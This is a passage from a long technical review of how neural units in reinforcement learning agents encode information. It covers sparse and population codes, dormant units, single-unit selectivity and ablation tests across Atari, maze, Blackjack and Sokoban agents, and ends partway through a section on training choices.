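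Curiosity is probably not the cause of the sparsity. Clay and colleagues had already found a sparse code in an earlier agent, which learned in the same environment from the game's own rewards (1 for entering a new floor or picking up a key, and 0.1 for an orb or an ordinary door). Numenta's *Viviane Clay on Sparse and Meaningful Representations Through Embodiment* (2020), the announcement of a talk on that work, adds that the sparse code arose without any explicit pressure towards sparsity. The earlier study also compared the agent with an autoencoder and a classifier. Their training frames came from the trained agent and were labelled automatically and then checked by hand (Clay, 2020, *Data from Neural Network Training in the Obstacle Tower Environment*).

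The earlier agent, also trained with PPO, reached level 8 on average. Clay reports in *Learning Semantically Meaningful Representations Through Embodiment* that the first three principal axes account for 46.68 per cent of the variance in the activity of the agent's 256 visual units, and the first twenty for 85.57 per cent. Given these figures, the participation ratio must be between about 5 and 12, which is higher than in Norton's fully trained Breakout agents, though the games and layers differ.

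### What the active units carry

A small number of active units can still represent a fact jointly. Fast concept mapping, the method named in the 2021 paper's title, starts from five pictures of something, such as a door to the next floor. It lists every pair of units active together in each picture and keeps the ten that recur most often. Each pair has a weight that depends on how often it occurred, and the weights sum to 1. A new picture counts as containing the door if the pairs active in it have a total weight above 0.2. In one test picture, six of the ten pairs were active, with a total weight of 0.66.

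Clay and colleagues tested each of six concepts on 250 pictures that contained it and 250 that showed other concepts, so guessing would be right half the time. The agent's layer gave higher accuracy than the autoencoder's for all six. Its accuracy was lowest for keys and the doors they open, which the agent had not learned to use well. Once a definition had two pairs, adding more made no significant difference. Clay and colleagues suggest this is because so few units are active. Eight active units form only 28 pairs.

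The layer is a sparse population code, since fast concept mapping identifies a door from a combination of a few active units. The comparison with the autoencoder is less informative, because the method records only whether each unit is above its average, and a dense code could hold the same facts in how strongly its units respond. A standard output layer trained on millions of labelled frames read the classifier's code more accurately than fast concept mapping did, so the simpler method left some of the information in that code unused.

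### From a pixel maze to Atari

Wang and colleagues measured far more networks, most of them in a much simpler environment. Their maze is a 15-by-15-pixel image in which the agent moves one pixel at a time and receives a reward of 1 at the goal. The agents were trained with DQN. In some, the layer under study was an ordinary ReLU layer with 32 or 640 units. The rest used FTA, an activation function designed to give sparse outputs. Most agents also learned an auxiliary task, such as reconstructing the image or predicting the next reward.

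Thirty such designs, each trained five times, gave 150 representations. Wang and colleagues froze each one and trained a new value network on top of it for each of the 173 possible goal positions, which made 25,950 combinations. A representation counted as having transferred to a new goal if the new network learned faster than an agent starting from scratch.

Some ReLU layers were sparse, and the sparsest of all 150 representations used ReLU, not FTA, although Wang and colleagues introduce ReLU as the option that produces a relatively dense code. The activation function therefore did not determine how sparse a layer became, even in one small maze with one learning algorithm. Sparsity had mostly settled by the time Wang and colleagues froze the layers, and only a few representations slowly became sparser with further training.

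Among the ReLU layers, sparsity had no clear relation to transfer. Layers with similar sparsity could do very well or very badly on the new goals, and the best had medium sparsity. Transfer depended more on two other properties. It was worse when the network above the layer had to do most of the computation of values, and when the layer did not distinguish states that happened to have the same value.

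The sparsity scores may also mix two kinds of layer, those with sparse codes and those with many dead units. Another of the paper's measures, orthogonality, helps to separate them:

Orthogonality = 1 − average of |cos θᵢⱼ| over all pairs of states i and j

Here θᵢⱼ is the angle between the two states' activity patterns. If activations are never negative, the cosine is zero only when the two states share no active unit. In the toy examples, the local code has an orthogonality of 1 and the population code has 0.67. Dead units can make the two codes look equally sparse, but the population code's orthogonality stays at 0.67 because units that are always zero don't change any angle.

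Dead units raise a layer's sparsity, but its orthogonality is still close to 0 if the remaining units fire at almost the same strengths in every state. The ReLU layers in the maze ranged from low to high orthogonality, so a high sparsity score does not prove that different states used different units.

Wang and colleagues then studied Rainbow, an agent that combines DQN with several later improvements. They trained it for 200 million frames on each of three Atari games, Freeway, Space Invaders and Breakout. Its representation was generally much sparser after training than that of the same network with random weights. Wang and colleagues report that it was also sparser than the maze agents' representations, but they don't give the sparsity values for this comparison.

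This difference may have more to do with the layer than with the agent or the game. The Rainbow measurements cover 3,136 units at the end of the convolutional layers, each tied to one position in the picture. Atari screens have large empty areas, so many of these units may have nothing to respond to in a given frame. Units in the maze agents' fully connected layer are not tied to positions in this way. The rise in sparsity during training is better evidence, because the same layer was measured before and after. Orthogonality also rose, which suggests that different frames came to use more distinct sets of units and that the extra zeros did not all come from dead units.

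### Units that fall silent during training

We can calculate how much of a layer's sparsity comes from dead units. If d is the share of dead units and s the share of zeros among the others, the share of zeros in the whole layer is

S = d + (1 − d)s

Suppose the working units are silent half the time, so s = 0.5. If 40 per cent of the layer's units die, S rises from 0.5 to 0.7 while the remaining units continue as before. To remove this effect, we can solve for s:

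s = (S − d) / (1 − d)

For the curious agent in Obstacle Tower, S is 0.9685 if we treat every unit below its threshold as zero, and d is 0.0898. These values give s = 0.965, so dead units explain almost none of that agent's sparsity. Making the same correction for the ReLU layers in the pixel maze would require the number of dead units in each layer.

The correction could be large in some agents. Sokar and colleagues, who documented the rise in inactive units in DQN, found the same pattern in a more sample-efficient Atari agent and in an agent that learned to control simulated bodies. In their analysis of the causes, they used the strictest threshold, τ = 0, which counts a unit as dormant only if its average absolute activation is zero. A unit that fires in even one sampled frame is therefore not dormant by this definition.

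To find out why units go dormant, they first trained an image classifier on a standard dataset. With fixed labels, the number of dormant units fell over time. When they shuffled the labels at intervals, the number rose, with sharp jumps at each shuffle. They then trained agents on a fixed set of recorded games, so that the frames no longer depended on what the agent did, and dormant units still accumulated. But when they also replaced the agent's learning targets with fixed random ones, the number fell. The main cause was therefore the moving targets, which change whenever the agent's own estimates change.

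Other activation functions reduced the effect only slightly. More updates per step of play increased it. The increase coincided with worse performance, but Sokar and colleagues do not claim to have proved that one caused the other.

Dormant units usually stayed dormant, and when Sokar and colleagues removed them during training, the agent's performance did not change. Dormancy therefore differs from a sparse code, in which a unit is silent in most frames but matters in the few where it fires. Performance improved when Sokar and colleagues periodically gave dormant units new incoming weights and set their outgoing weights to zero, so that the units could start learning again. They also trained a network with many dormant units to imitate a good agent. The network's performance got worse as training went on, while a network with random starting weights kept improving.

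Moving targets are one difference between the curious agent in Obstacle Tower and its two comparison networks. They could have silenced some of the agent's units, but only about 23 of its 256 units were constant, too few for dormancy to explain its sparse code. If moving targets contributed to the sparse code, they must also have made the working units respond more rarely, an effect Sokar and colleagues did not test.

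### Is there a typical number?

The studies differ in almost everything that could affect a count.

| Study and agent | Layer | Activation function | Reward | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clay and colleagues, PPO in a 3D maze | Last hidden layer, 256 units | Not named | Curiosity | 8,400 frames | 8 units above their own average |
| Wang and colleagues, DQN in a pixel maze | Fully connected, 32 or 640 units | ReLU | 1 at the goal | 1,000 transitions from random play | Wide differences in sparsity |
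| Wang and colleagues, Rainbow on Atari | Convolutional output, 3,136 units | ReLU | Game rewards | Three games | Sparser than the maze agents |
| Sokar and colleagues, DQN on Atari | Whole network | ReLU | Game rewards | Two games in the main analysis | Share of dormant units rises |

These results support the claim that reinforcement learning can produce a sparse layer even when nothing in the training encourages sparsity, but they don't establish how often this happens or how many units are typically active. In Liu and colleagues' ordinary Puddle World network, whose last hidden layer also had 256 units, two states shared 54.0 active units on average, so the average number active in a single state must have been at least that high. This is nearly seven times the figure for Obstacle Tower, though part of the gap may come from the different definitions of "active".

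A count of silent units would be of little use for some agents. Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning*, used PPO to train agents to find an invisible target in a small arena, sometimes with a shortcut open. They examined a recurrent layer of 64 units, which carries information from one step to the next. The layer encoded the agent's planned path in the joint activity of its units, not in single units. These are standard gated units whose outputs lie between −1 and 1 and are hardly ever exactly zero, so almost every unit would count as active in every frame, whatever the layer had learned.

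The same caution applies to larger agents such as vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) treats the hidden activations of such a model as dense and trains a sparse autoencoder on them, using 500 recorded attempts at tasks. The autoencoder has 2,048 features and keeps at most 64 of them (3.1 per cent) active at a time. That is almost the same share as in the Obstacle Tower agent, but here the researchers chose the limit for the autoencoder, so it doesn't show how many of the robot model's own units are active.

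## Do single units in trained agents stand for single things?

Some units do, but it is hard to tell how typical they are. Known examples include a channel that responds to submarines in an Atari agent, a unit that is active when a teammate holds the flag in a team shooting game, and channels that mark planned moves in an agent that solves box-pushing puzzles. When researchers inspected every channel in the puzzle agent's hidden state, more than half either combined several directions of movement or had no clear meaning.

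### Sparse activity and clear meaning

The number of active units limits how often an average unit responds, but not what it responds to. In the Obstacle Tower agent, about 8 of 256 units were active at a time, so the average unit was active in about 260 of the 8,400 recorded frames. Those frames might all show the same kind of door, or 90 might show a key, 90 a blue orb and 80 a stretch of bare wall. The layer would be equally sparse in both cases. The success of fast concept mapping doesn't show that each unit stands for one thing either, because that method recognises a door from pairs of units.

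A unit can stand for a single thing even in a layer where nearly all units are active. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, found the flag unit in an LSTM, a common type of recurrent layer. LSTM units, like the gated units in Liu and Borisyuk's navigation agent, are hardly ever exactly zero. Yet a threshold on one unit was enough to tell whether a teammate had the flag. The puzzle agent represents its planned moves in a convolutional LSTM.

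### Finding a clear unit

The simplest way to find a unit that stands for a single thing is to watch the network while it plays. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) collects agents trained by seven algorithms on 55 Atari games, all with the same design of three convolutional layers. Its software makes movies that show every unit's activation next to the game. One of these movies showed an agent trained on Seaquest with Ape-X, a high-performing variant of DQN, and helped the researchers spot a channel in the third convolutional layer that seemed to detect submarines. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine and shoots at sharks and enemy submarines.

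To check their impression, they let the agent play, recorded the channel's map for every frame, and ranked the maps by peak value. They then cut out the part of the frame that had produced the peak in each of the top maps, and these patches showed submarines.

This check has two weaknesses. In this architecture, a unit in the third layer receives input from a patch of 36 by 36 pixels, nearly a fifth of the picture, so the patch can contain more than a submarine. The method also uses only the strongest responses, so it would miss any submarines that did not activate the channel, as well as a weaker response to sharks.

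Jaderberg and colleagues could count both kinds of error because they had the true state of the game at every step from the game engine. Their agents played Capture the Flag in a modified version of the shooter Quake III Arena, where teams of two score by carrying the opponents' flag back to their own base. The researchers recorded 100 matches of 4,500 steps each. For a given fact about the game, they trained a decision tree with a single split, which uses one threshold on one unit. They called the unit distinctly selective if the tree was correct in more than 97 per cent of the 450,000 steps.

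Always answering "no" passes this test for any event that occurs in fewer than 3 per cent of steps. Counting a coin probe's correct answers has the same weakness for rare facts.

One of the selective units in the Capture the Flag agent encodes whether an opponent is holding a flag. Jaderberg and colleagues measured which pixels affected this unit most in one recorded situation. The most influential pixels were first those of the opponent with the flag, then those of both opponents, and finally, after the carrier had lost the flag, those of the information displayed on the screen. Cutting out image patches, as in Seaquest, might have made the unit seem to have several unrelated triggers, because its activity makes sense only in terms of a fact about the game.

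### Labelling units with formulas

A researcher who tests only one fact may miss a better description of the same unit. Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, searched for descriptions automatically. They began with simple statements that are either true or false in a given state, such as "the player's sum is 17" or "the left leg is touching the ground". A search then joined these statements with "and", "or" and "not", kept the ten best formulas at each stage, and stopped at a length of five. The matching score is the Jaccard similarity:

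J = (states where the unit is active and the formula is true) / (states where at least one of the two holds)

A perfect match gives a J of 1. With the formula as the prediction and the unit's activity as the correct answer, F1 equals 2J / (1 + J), so a J of 0.60 corresponds to an F1 of 0.75.

Jiang and colleagues trained DQN agents on Blackjack and on Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, and a PPO agent on a version of Lunar Lander with continuous controls. They examined the 64-unit second hidden layer on 10,000 states per game. They counted a unit as active if its value was positive, and excluded units active in 5 per cent of states or fewer. For Blackjack, they list five representative units, with the weights that connect each unit to the values of the two actions.

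| Unit | Best formula, in words | J | Weight to "stick" | Weight to "hit" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | The player's sum is 17 to 21 | 0.92 | 0.371 | 0.157 |
| 13 | The player's sum is 6 to 10 | 0.79 | −0.811 | −0.352 |
| 17 | The dealer shows 7 to 10 | 0.89 | −0.195 | −0.083 |
| 6 | The player's sum is not 9, 10 or 11 | 0.89 | 0.078 | −0.189 |
| 60 | Roughly, 20 or 21 without a usable ace, against a dealer's 10 | 0.60 | −0.148 | −0.268 |

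Unit 28 is easy to understand. It is active for high sums, where another card would probably take the player over 21, and it raises the value of sticking more than the value of hitting. The formula for unit 6 scores nearly as high but is much less informative. If a unit is active in 9,000 of 10,000 states, a formula that is always true scores 0.90. A formula that excludes only three sums can therefore score well just because the unit is nearly always active, so the score should be compared with the share of states in which the unit is active.

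The search also raises scores. Blackjack has 33 simple statements (21 for the player's sum, ten for the dealer's card and two for the ace), which can form 237,336 "or" formulas of length five. With so many candidates, some formula may fit even a unit that has no simple meaning. Running the same search on an untrained network would show how high the scores go by chance.

A formula for when a unit is active doesn't settle whether the unit stands for one thing. "17 or 18 or 19 or 20 or 21" contains five statements, but to a Blackjack player it is a single idea. Unit 19 in Lunar Lander also stands for one idea, since it is active when either leg touches the ground. Unit 50's formula involves height, horizontal position and sideways speed. Jiang and colleagues interpret the unit as representing manoeuvres at high altitude, but one could also say it has mixed selectivity. The continuous version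 of Lunar Lander gave similar results.

### Which agents develop clear units?

Such and colleagues found no submarine unit in the agents trained by their two evolutionary methods, and these agents' activity looked more distributed. One method, evolution strategies, tries many random changes to a network's weights and moves the weights towards the changes that score best. The other, a genetic algorithm, keeps the best networks and mutates them.

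This qualitative comparison rests on watching activations, with no count of specialised units or threshold for calling a unit specialised, and a viewer can miss a unit. The agents also played Seaquest differently. Both evolutionary methods tended to settle on the same inferior behaviour as A2C, which trains action probabilities by gradients, while Ape-X reached different parts of the game. If the inferior behaviour makes little use of where the enemy submarines are, an agent is less likely to develop a submarine unit, however it was trained. Looking for such a unit in the A2C agents would help separate the effects of training method and behaviour.

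Some numerical evidence suggests that evolution produces different networks than gradient training does. Each Atari agent receives the four most recent frames at once. The first layer's weights were larger for the present frame than for the earlier ones in the agents trained by gradients, but not in the evolutionary agents. However, we can't infer from these first-layer weights how selective the units in the third layer are.

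In Capture the Flag, the selectivity of single units changed during training. After 45,000 games, the agent's activity carried the fact that a teammate held the flag, but spread over many units, so a researcher who examined only this early agent would have called it a population code. By about 200,000 games, one unit was enough to tell whether a teammate held the flag. The network's architecture stayed the same throughout, so it doesn't by itself determine whether a fact is localised.

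Jaderberg and colleagues also compared this agent with one that learned by playing against itself for hand-designed rewards. Their main agent had four highly selective units and the other had two. Unlike the other, the main agent trained within a population of 30, learned its own internal rewards, and had a recurrent network that worked at two speeds, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. Both counts are also small compared with what probes could read from the whole recurrent state, which the researchers tested on 200 yes-or-no questions about the game.

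### The problem of hand-picked units

The main objection to findings like the submarine channel is that people report the units that look striking. The Atari collection contains at least 1,155 networks (seven algorithms, 55 games and at least three runs of each), each with 64 channels in its third layer, or about 74,000 channels in total. If only one in a thousand had a clear meaning, there would still be about 74 striking examples. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) warns that the appeal of units with simple meanings can lead researchers to rely too much on intuition.

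Choosing units by a rule that ignores their appearance reduces this bias. For one DQN agent and one Rainbow agent playing Freeway, Such and colleagues generated the images that most strongly activated the first three units of the first fully connected layer. One of the six units, in the Rainbow agent, seemed to respond to the lanes of the road, and the other five were unclear. The unclear units are as informative as the clear one, but six units are too few to estimate a rate, and the game itself may have been chosen because it gave a good picture.

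Labelling every unit is a better solution. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) did this in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* for a network trained by reinforcement learning to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The training levels were 10 by 10 squares with four boxes. The network's hidden state has three layers of 32 channels, and each channel holds one value per square. The team inspected all 96 channels by hand.

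| Group | Channels | What a high value marks |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A future push in one direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | A future step by the agent in one direction |
| Combined paths | 29 | Movement in two or more directions |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 4 | The action the agent is about to take |
| Next action, at every square | 4 | The action the agent is about to take |
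| Entities | 8 | Targets, boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | No pattern that the researchers could identify |

In a channel for pushing boxes right, a high value at a square means the agent will later push a box right from that square. A single unit can therefore stand for one planned push. The whole plan is a pattern over many units, because each push appears at its own square in the channel for its direction. Each direction has several channels, including six for pushing boxes down. Some hold moves for the near future and others hold later moves, which lets the network store plans for two boxes that will cross the same square in different directions.

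The 29 combined channels show mild mixed selectivity, since their directions all belong to the same plan. Even a box-movement unit has more than one use, because its negative values mark obstacles such as walls. These negative values spread back along a planned path until the network drops that path.

The labels also leave much of the activity unexplained. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel from 17 features, five about the present board and 12 about coming movements. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.66 for box-movement channels, 0.51 for agent-movement channels and 0.48 for combined-path channels. Even a correlation of 0.66 accounts for less than half of the variance. Unlabelled channels averaged 0.40, not far below the combined-path channels. The researchers regard these figures as lower bounds, because a linear model of yes-or-no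 features can't capture a path that the network represents for a few steps and then abandons. A simple automatic labelling method supported their findings in four other networks trained from different random starts.

Other agents show stronger mixing. The CoinRun agent had a direction that responded both to coins and to moving right at full speed. Meyes and colleagues correlated the activity of all 400 first-layer units in their agent for balancing a pole on a cart with the agent's actions. When they removed units 100 to 119 or units 270 to 289, the agent failed at the task and the correlations generally became stronger. Across the ablations, versions with less distinct correlations tended to earn higher returns. This suggests that good control didn't depend on having particular units for particular actions. It isn't conclusive, because a failing agent also visits different states, which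 alone can change the correlations.

### Does the agent use the unit?

Even if a unit responds only to X, the agent may not use it for X. Later layers may ignore the unit, other units may do the same job, or the unit may help with something that usually happens at the same time as X. To find out, a researcher has to change the unit while keeping the input the same.

With a sum of 20 against a dealer's 9, unit 28 had a value of 2.04 and the agent chose to stick. When Jiang and colleagues lowered the sum to 14, the unit's value fell to −1.03 and the agent chose to hit. They present this as evidence of a causal link between the unit's value and the agent's choice. But a lower sum can change every unit in the network, and any competent Blackjack player would switch from sticking to hitting, so the result would look the same if unit 28 had no influence on the choice.

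The weights allow a better prediction. When unit 28 is at 2.04, it adds 0.76 to the value of sticking and 0.32 to the value of hitting, which favors sticking by 0.44. Setting the unit to zero while the sum stays at 20 would remove this advantage. If the agent had preferred sticking by more than 0.44, it would still stick, so unit 28 would have contributed to the decision but not been necessary for it.

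Taufeeque and colleagues intervened on the Sokoban network itself, which starts each step from its previous hidden state. They erased what chosen channels had stored by setting their previous values to zero and letting the network recompute them from the current picture and the other channels. Erasing the 59 path channels (box movement, agent movement and combined paths) reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Part of that gap could come from the larger number of path channels, so they also erased a random 37 of them, and the share fell by 41.3 per cent. The network therefore relies on the path channels to carry its plan from one step to the next.

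In another experiment, the researchers edited the channels' current values to make the agent take a different action. Over 10,000 steps, editing the channels that show the next action at every square worked 99.7 per cent of the time. These channels were among the 37 whose stored values hardly mattered. The network recomputes them at each step, so losing their old values does little damage, but their current values almost completely determine the action. Whether a channel seems important therefore depends on whether the experiment changes its stored values or its current ones.

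Editing the box-movement channels worked 86.3 per cent of the time, and editing the agent-movement channels worked 53.2 per cent of the time. Taufeeque and colleagues say the second figure is lower because the agent-movement channels affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test also included steps where it was. A unit with a clear meaning can therefore affect the agent's action in some situations and not in others.

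They also tested what negative values at particular squares mean. In a level built for the test, one possible path ran into a wall, and negative values at the wall normally made the network abandon that path. When the researchers made those values positive, the network planned a path straight through the wall. This is stronger evidence about meaning than a drop in score, because the change produced the specific mistake we would expect if the label were right.

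In *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent*, the activity of some units in a simulated rat's network was a poor guide to their effect on behaviour. The network has a recurrent core and separate policy layers that control movement. Some core units changed their activity strongly during a behaviour, but silencing them didn't prevent the behaviour and only slightly affected how the rat directed its movements towards objects. The researchers then imposed on the core the average activity they had recorded during a spinning jump. This rarely produced a spin and more often produced short dashes like those the rat makes when searching. Someone who saw only the recordings could easily have concluded that these units make the rat spin.

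Ablation can also miss a unit's effect if the measure is too coarse. *Selectivity considered harmful* describes how removing class-selective units from image classifiers damaged recognition of particular classes, though not always the classes those units were selective for. Gains on other classes could leave overall accuracy unchanged. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports only a weak correlation, of magnitude about 0.22, between a unit's selectivity and the largest accuracy loss its removal caused in any class. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant. An agent's score could hide specific damage in the same way because it sums over thousands of decisions. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* suggests looking for large changes in the network's output as well as in its performance.

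To test the submarine channel this way, a researcher would take recorded frames with and without submarines, set the channel to zero in both groups, and compare the changes in the action values with those caused by removing other similarly active channels. If the changes were large only when a submarine was present, the agent would probably be using the channel to respond to submarines. That would resolve the doubt about this channel, but it wouldn't show that the other 63 channels in the layer are equally clear.

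Ablation can't show whether an agent needs selective units in order to learn. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, networks that classify inputs don't need to learn class-selective units, and learning them can sometimes make the network worse. Testing this in agents would require changing how they are trained.

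## Can an agent be trained to have one code or the other?

An agent can be trained to have either code, at least in a layer that the designer chooses. To make the code sparse, the designer can use an activation function that forces most of the layer's units to zero, or a training penalty that pushes them toward zero. To make a population code, the designer can spread each number over a group of units. Researchers built these methods to make agents learn better or use less power, and they rarely tested whether the resulting agents were easier to read.

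### One number in several bins

*Fuzzy Tiling Activations* (Pan, Banman and White, 2019) introduced the fuzzy tiling activation (FTA). An ordinary rectified unit turns a weighted sum into one activation, whereas FTA turns it into k activations, one for each of k bins, and most of them are zero.

Suppose that the sum z lies between 0 and 1 and that there are four bins, each of width δ = 0.25. Their lower edges are c = (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75). FTA first computes how far z is from each bin:

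distance = max(c − z, 0) + max(z − δ − c, 0)

For z = 0.3, the first term is (0, 0, 0.2, 0.45), which measures how far each bin starts above z. The second is (0.05, 0, 0, 0), which measures how far each bin ends below z. Their sum is (0.05, 0, 0.2, 0.45), and the only zero belongs to the bin that contains z. Plain binning would output 1 for that bin and 0 for the rest, giving (0, 1, 0, 0).

With plain binning, the output stays the same when z changes slightly, so gradient training gets no signal, and values in the same bin can't be told apart. FTA therefore also activates any bin whose distance from z is below a threshold η, setting its activation to 1 minus that distance. With η = 0.1, z = 0.3 gives (0.95, 1, 0, 0) and z = 0.32 gives (0.93, 1, 0, 0), so the two values can be distinguished. z = 0.7 gives (0, 0, 1, 0.95), which shares no active bin with either.

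A larger η makes the code less sparse. With η = 0.25, the outputs for 0.3 and 0.7 become (0.95, 1, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8, 1, 0.95), which share two active bins. But with η = 0.1, the output is still flat near the middle of each bin. Pan and colleagues recommend η = δ because it is the smallest value that guarantees a gradient everywhere in the range.

Each sum produces at most 2⌊η/δ⌋ + 3 nonzero activations, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. When η = δ, the limit is five, but the usual number is three (the bin that contains z and its two neighbours). Three is 15 per cent of 20 bins and 7.5 per cent of 40. Pan and colleagues measured 14 and 7 per cent in agents trained on Lunar Lander. The sparsity was there from the start of training and hardly changed, because it comes from the arithmetic and not from anything the agent learned.

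### A penalty for busy units

Liu and colleagues kept the ordinary rectified units and changed the training objective. Their distributional regulariser encourages each unit's activations, taken over many inputs, to follow a chosen distribution. They chose the exponential distribution with mean β, which has its highest density at zero. If a unit's actual mean over a batch of inputs is β̂, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

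penalty = log(β̂/β) + β/β̂ − 1

With a target of β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.81 for a unit with a mean of 0.5, 0.19 for a unit with a mean of 0.2, and zero for a unit on target. However, the formula also penalises units that are less active than the target. The penalty is 0.31 for a mean of 0.05 and 2.39 for a mean of 0.02, so training would push these units to become more active. Liu and colleagues therefore set the penalty to zero whenever β̂ is at or below β. In their tests, the original penalty sometimes made the layer denser than having no penalty did, while the clipped version always made it sparser.

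The penalty depends only on a unit's mean, so it doesn't guarantee sparse activity. A unit that outputs 0.1 for every input has the same mean as one that outputs 1 for a tenth of them and 0 for the rest. Liu and colleagues saw this problem with sigmoid units, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1 and practically never reach zero. Under a similar penalty, every sigmoid unit stayed active for every sample. The method needs rectified units, which can output exactly zero.

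They also tried a more direct approach, which keeps the k largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. It tended to produce dead units and often discarded substantial activations.

### Why fewer shared units can help learning

To test whether sparse activity helps an agent learn, Liu and colleagues separated learning the representation from learning to act. They first trained a network with hidden layers of 32 and 256 units to predict values, using data from a fixed policy that explored widely. They then froze both layers and trained an agent to act by adjusting only the weights from the last hidden layer to the action values. The agent updated these weights after every step with Sarsa, a method that learns from the agent's current behaviour.

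The four tasks were Mountain Car, Puddle World, Acrobot and Catcher, which researchers usually consider easy. Agents with the sparse layer learned all four. Agents with an ordinary layer did badly on all four, learning nothing in Catcher and getting better and then worse in Mountain Car. Neither penalties on the weights nor dropout, which switches off random units during training, reliably helped. Dropout did work in Puddle World, the only task where it produced a fairly sparse layer.

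Liu and colleagues attribute the result to less interference between updates, the effect that the toy codes illustrated. If φ(s) is the list of activations in state s, an update in s with step size α and error e changes the value of another state s′ by

α · e · (φ(s) · φ(s′))

The dot product is zero if the two states share no active unit, and it tends to be larger the more active units they share.

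Their measurements in Puddle World fit this explanation. Pairs of states shared an average of 31.2 active units with dropout, which worked, and 111.5 with a penalty on squared weights, which didn't. In the sparse network, the estimated values of five chosen states stayed in the right order and approached the true values. In the ordinary network and the networks with weight penalties, the estimates tended to fall together, as they would if bad experiences in one state lowered the values of others.

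The formula is exact only because the hidden layers were frozen. When an agent trains its whole network, an update also changes earlier weights that both states use, so states with no shared units in the last layer can still interfere. Too little sharing is also harmful. In Catcher, penalties on the activations left only 2 to 3 per cent of units active, and the agents did poorly. Pan and colleagues found that FTA also failed in Lunar Lander when they made its range very narrow. States then shared few active units, probably too few for the agent to generalise.

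### Learning and transfer with FTA

Pan and colleagues put the same idea to a harder test by training whole networks during play. DQN normally relies on a target network, an older copy of the network that keeps the learning targets from changing at every step. With FTA in the last hidden layer, DQN learned faster without this copy than with it in Mountain Car, CartPole and Acrobot. An ordinary layer enlarged to the same 1,280 units didn't bring the same improvement, so the number of units can't explain it. Lunar Lander was an exception until they narrowed the range of the bins from [−20, 20] to [−1, 1]. In simulated robot tasks with continuous actions, FTA often performed about as well as the standard method and sometimes better, but not always.

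In the maze agents that Wang and colleagues trained, almost all the frozen FTA layers helped a new agent learn other goals faster than it would have from scratch, even goals unlike the original one. Ordinary ReLU layers did better than FTA on very similar goals and much worse on dissimilar ones. Switching to FTA made more difference to transfer than adding any of the auxiliary tasks.

Sparsity itself may not be the reason FTA transferred well. The sparsest layers in the study used ReLU, and the best FTA layers were among the less sparse FTA layers. Wang and colleagues suspect that FTA helped because it left less work for the value network above it and kept states distinct even when their values were similar. FTA's success is therefore stronger evidence for binning than for sparse activity in general.

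### Spreading each number over a population

In contrast, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Population-Coded Spiking Neural Network for Continuous Control* (Tang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot controller designed to use a population code. Its policy network, PopSAN, is built from spiking units, which send brief all-or-nothing pulses instead of graded activations. Such networks use little power on specialized chips, but a single spiking unit is imprecise. Over five time steps it can fire between zero and five times, so it can express only six values.

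PopSAN therefore gives each number in the observation, such as a joint angle, its own population of units. Each unit has a preferred value μ and a tuning width σ, and the number s stimulates it with strength

A = exp(−½ ((s − μ)/σ)²)

Suppose five units have preferred values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, all with a width of 0.5. An angle of 0.2 stimulates them at about 0.06, 0.38, 0.92, 0.84 and 0.28. In the deterministic version of the encoder, each unit adds its stimulation to a running total at every step, fires when the total exceeds about 1, and then subtracts roughly that amount. After five steps, the units have fired 0, 1, 4, 4 and 1 times. The units at 0 and 0.5 fired equally often, which suggests a value between them, and the other three units narrow it down further.

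The spikes pass through two hidden layers of 256 units to the output populations, one for each dimension of the action. PopSAN multiplies each output unit's firing rate over the five steps by a learned weight, then sums the results within each population and adds a constant to get that dimension of the action. This resembles the population vector for the motor cortex, except that training sets the weights. A single output unit can have six firing rates, while ten units together allow about 60 million combinations.

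Tang and colleagues tested populations of 2, 3, 5 and 10 units per dimension. Smaller input populations lowered the reward. Larger output populations raised it, and they also covered a wider range of actions and contained redundant units. Training the preferred values and widths worked better than fixing them at every input size. With ten units per dimension, PopSAN matched ordinary networks on the simulated robot tasks. A spiking network with a single unit per dimension did worse, even with 25 time steps instead of five.

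FTA and PopSAN both spread a number over units with overlapping ranges, so their codes are more alike than their names suggest. Pan and colleagues also tested an agent that replaced FTA's bins with Gaussian curves at the same spacing. About 99 per cent of its activations were nonzero, against 14 per cent for FTA, because a Gaussian never falls exactly to zero. Much of the difference in measured sparsity therefore depends on whether the weak responses at the edges are cut off. PopSAN's use of population coding at its input and output also doesn't determine which code its hidden layers learn.

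### What changes the code without being asked to

Some training choices change the code as a side effect. Dropout made the activity of Liu and colleagues' network sparser in one task, and penalties on the weights made it denser. In Wang and colleagues' maze, one auxiliary task was to learn the values of reaching five extra goals. It raised the orthogonality of a ReLU layer from very low to moderate, which means that different states came to have more distinct activity patterns.

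The variety of the training levels may matter too. The CoinRun agent learned on randomly generated levels. The team that trained it then trained more agents on fixed sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels, two for each set size. Two researchers separately rated eight features of each agent without being told how many levels it had seen. They judged whether a feature consistently picked out the same kind of object, and whether its effect on the value function made sense. For instance, a feature that picked out background decoration shouldn't affect the value.

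| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features rated interpretable | Range of the four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
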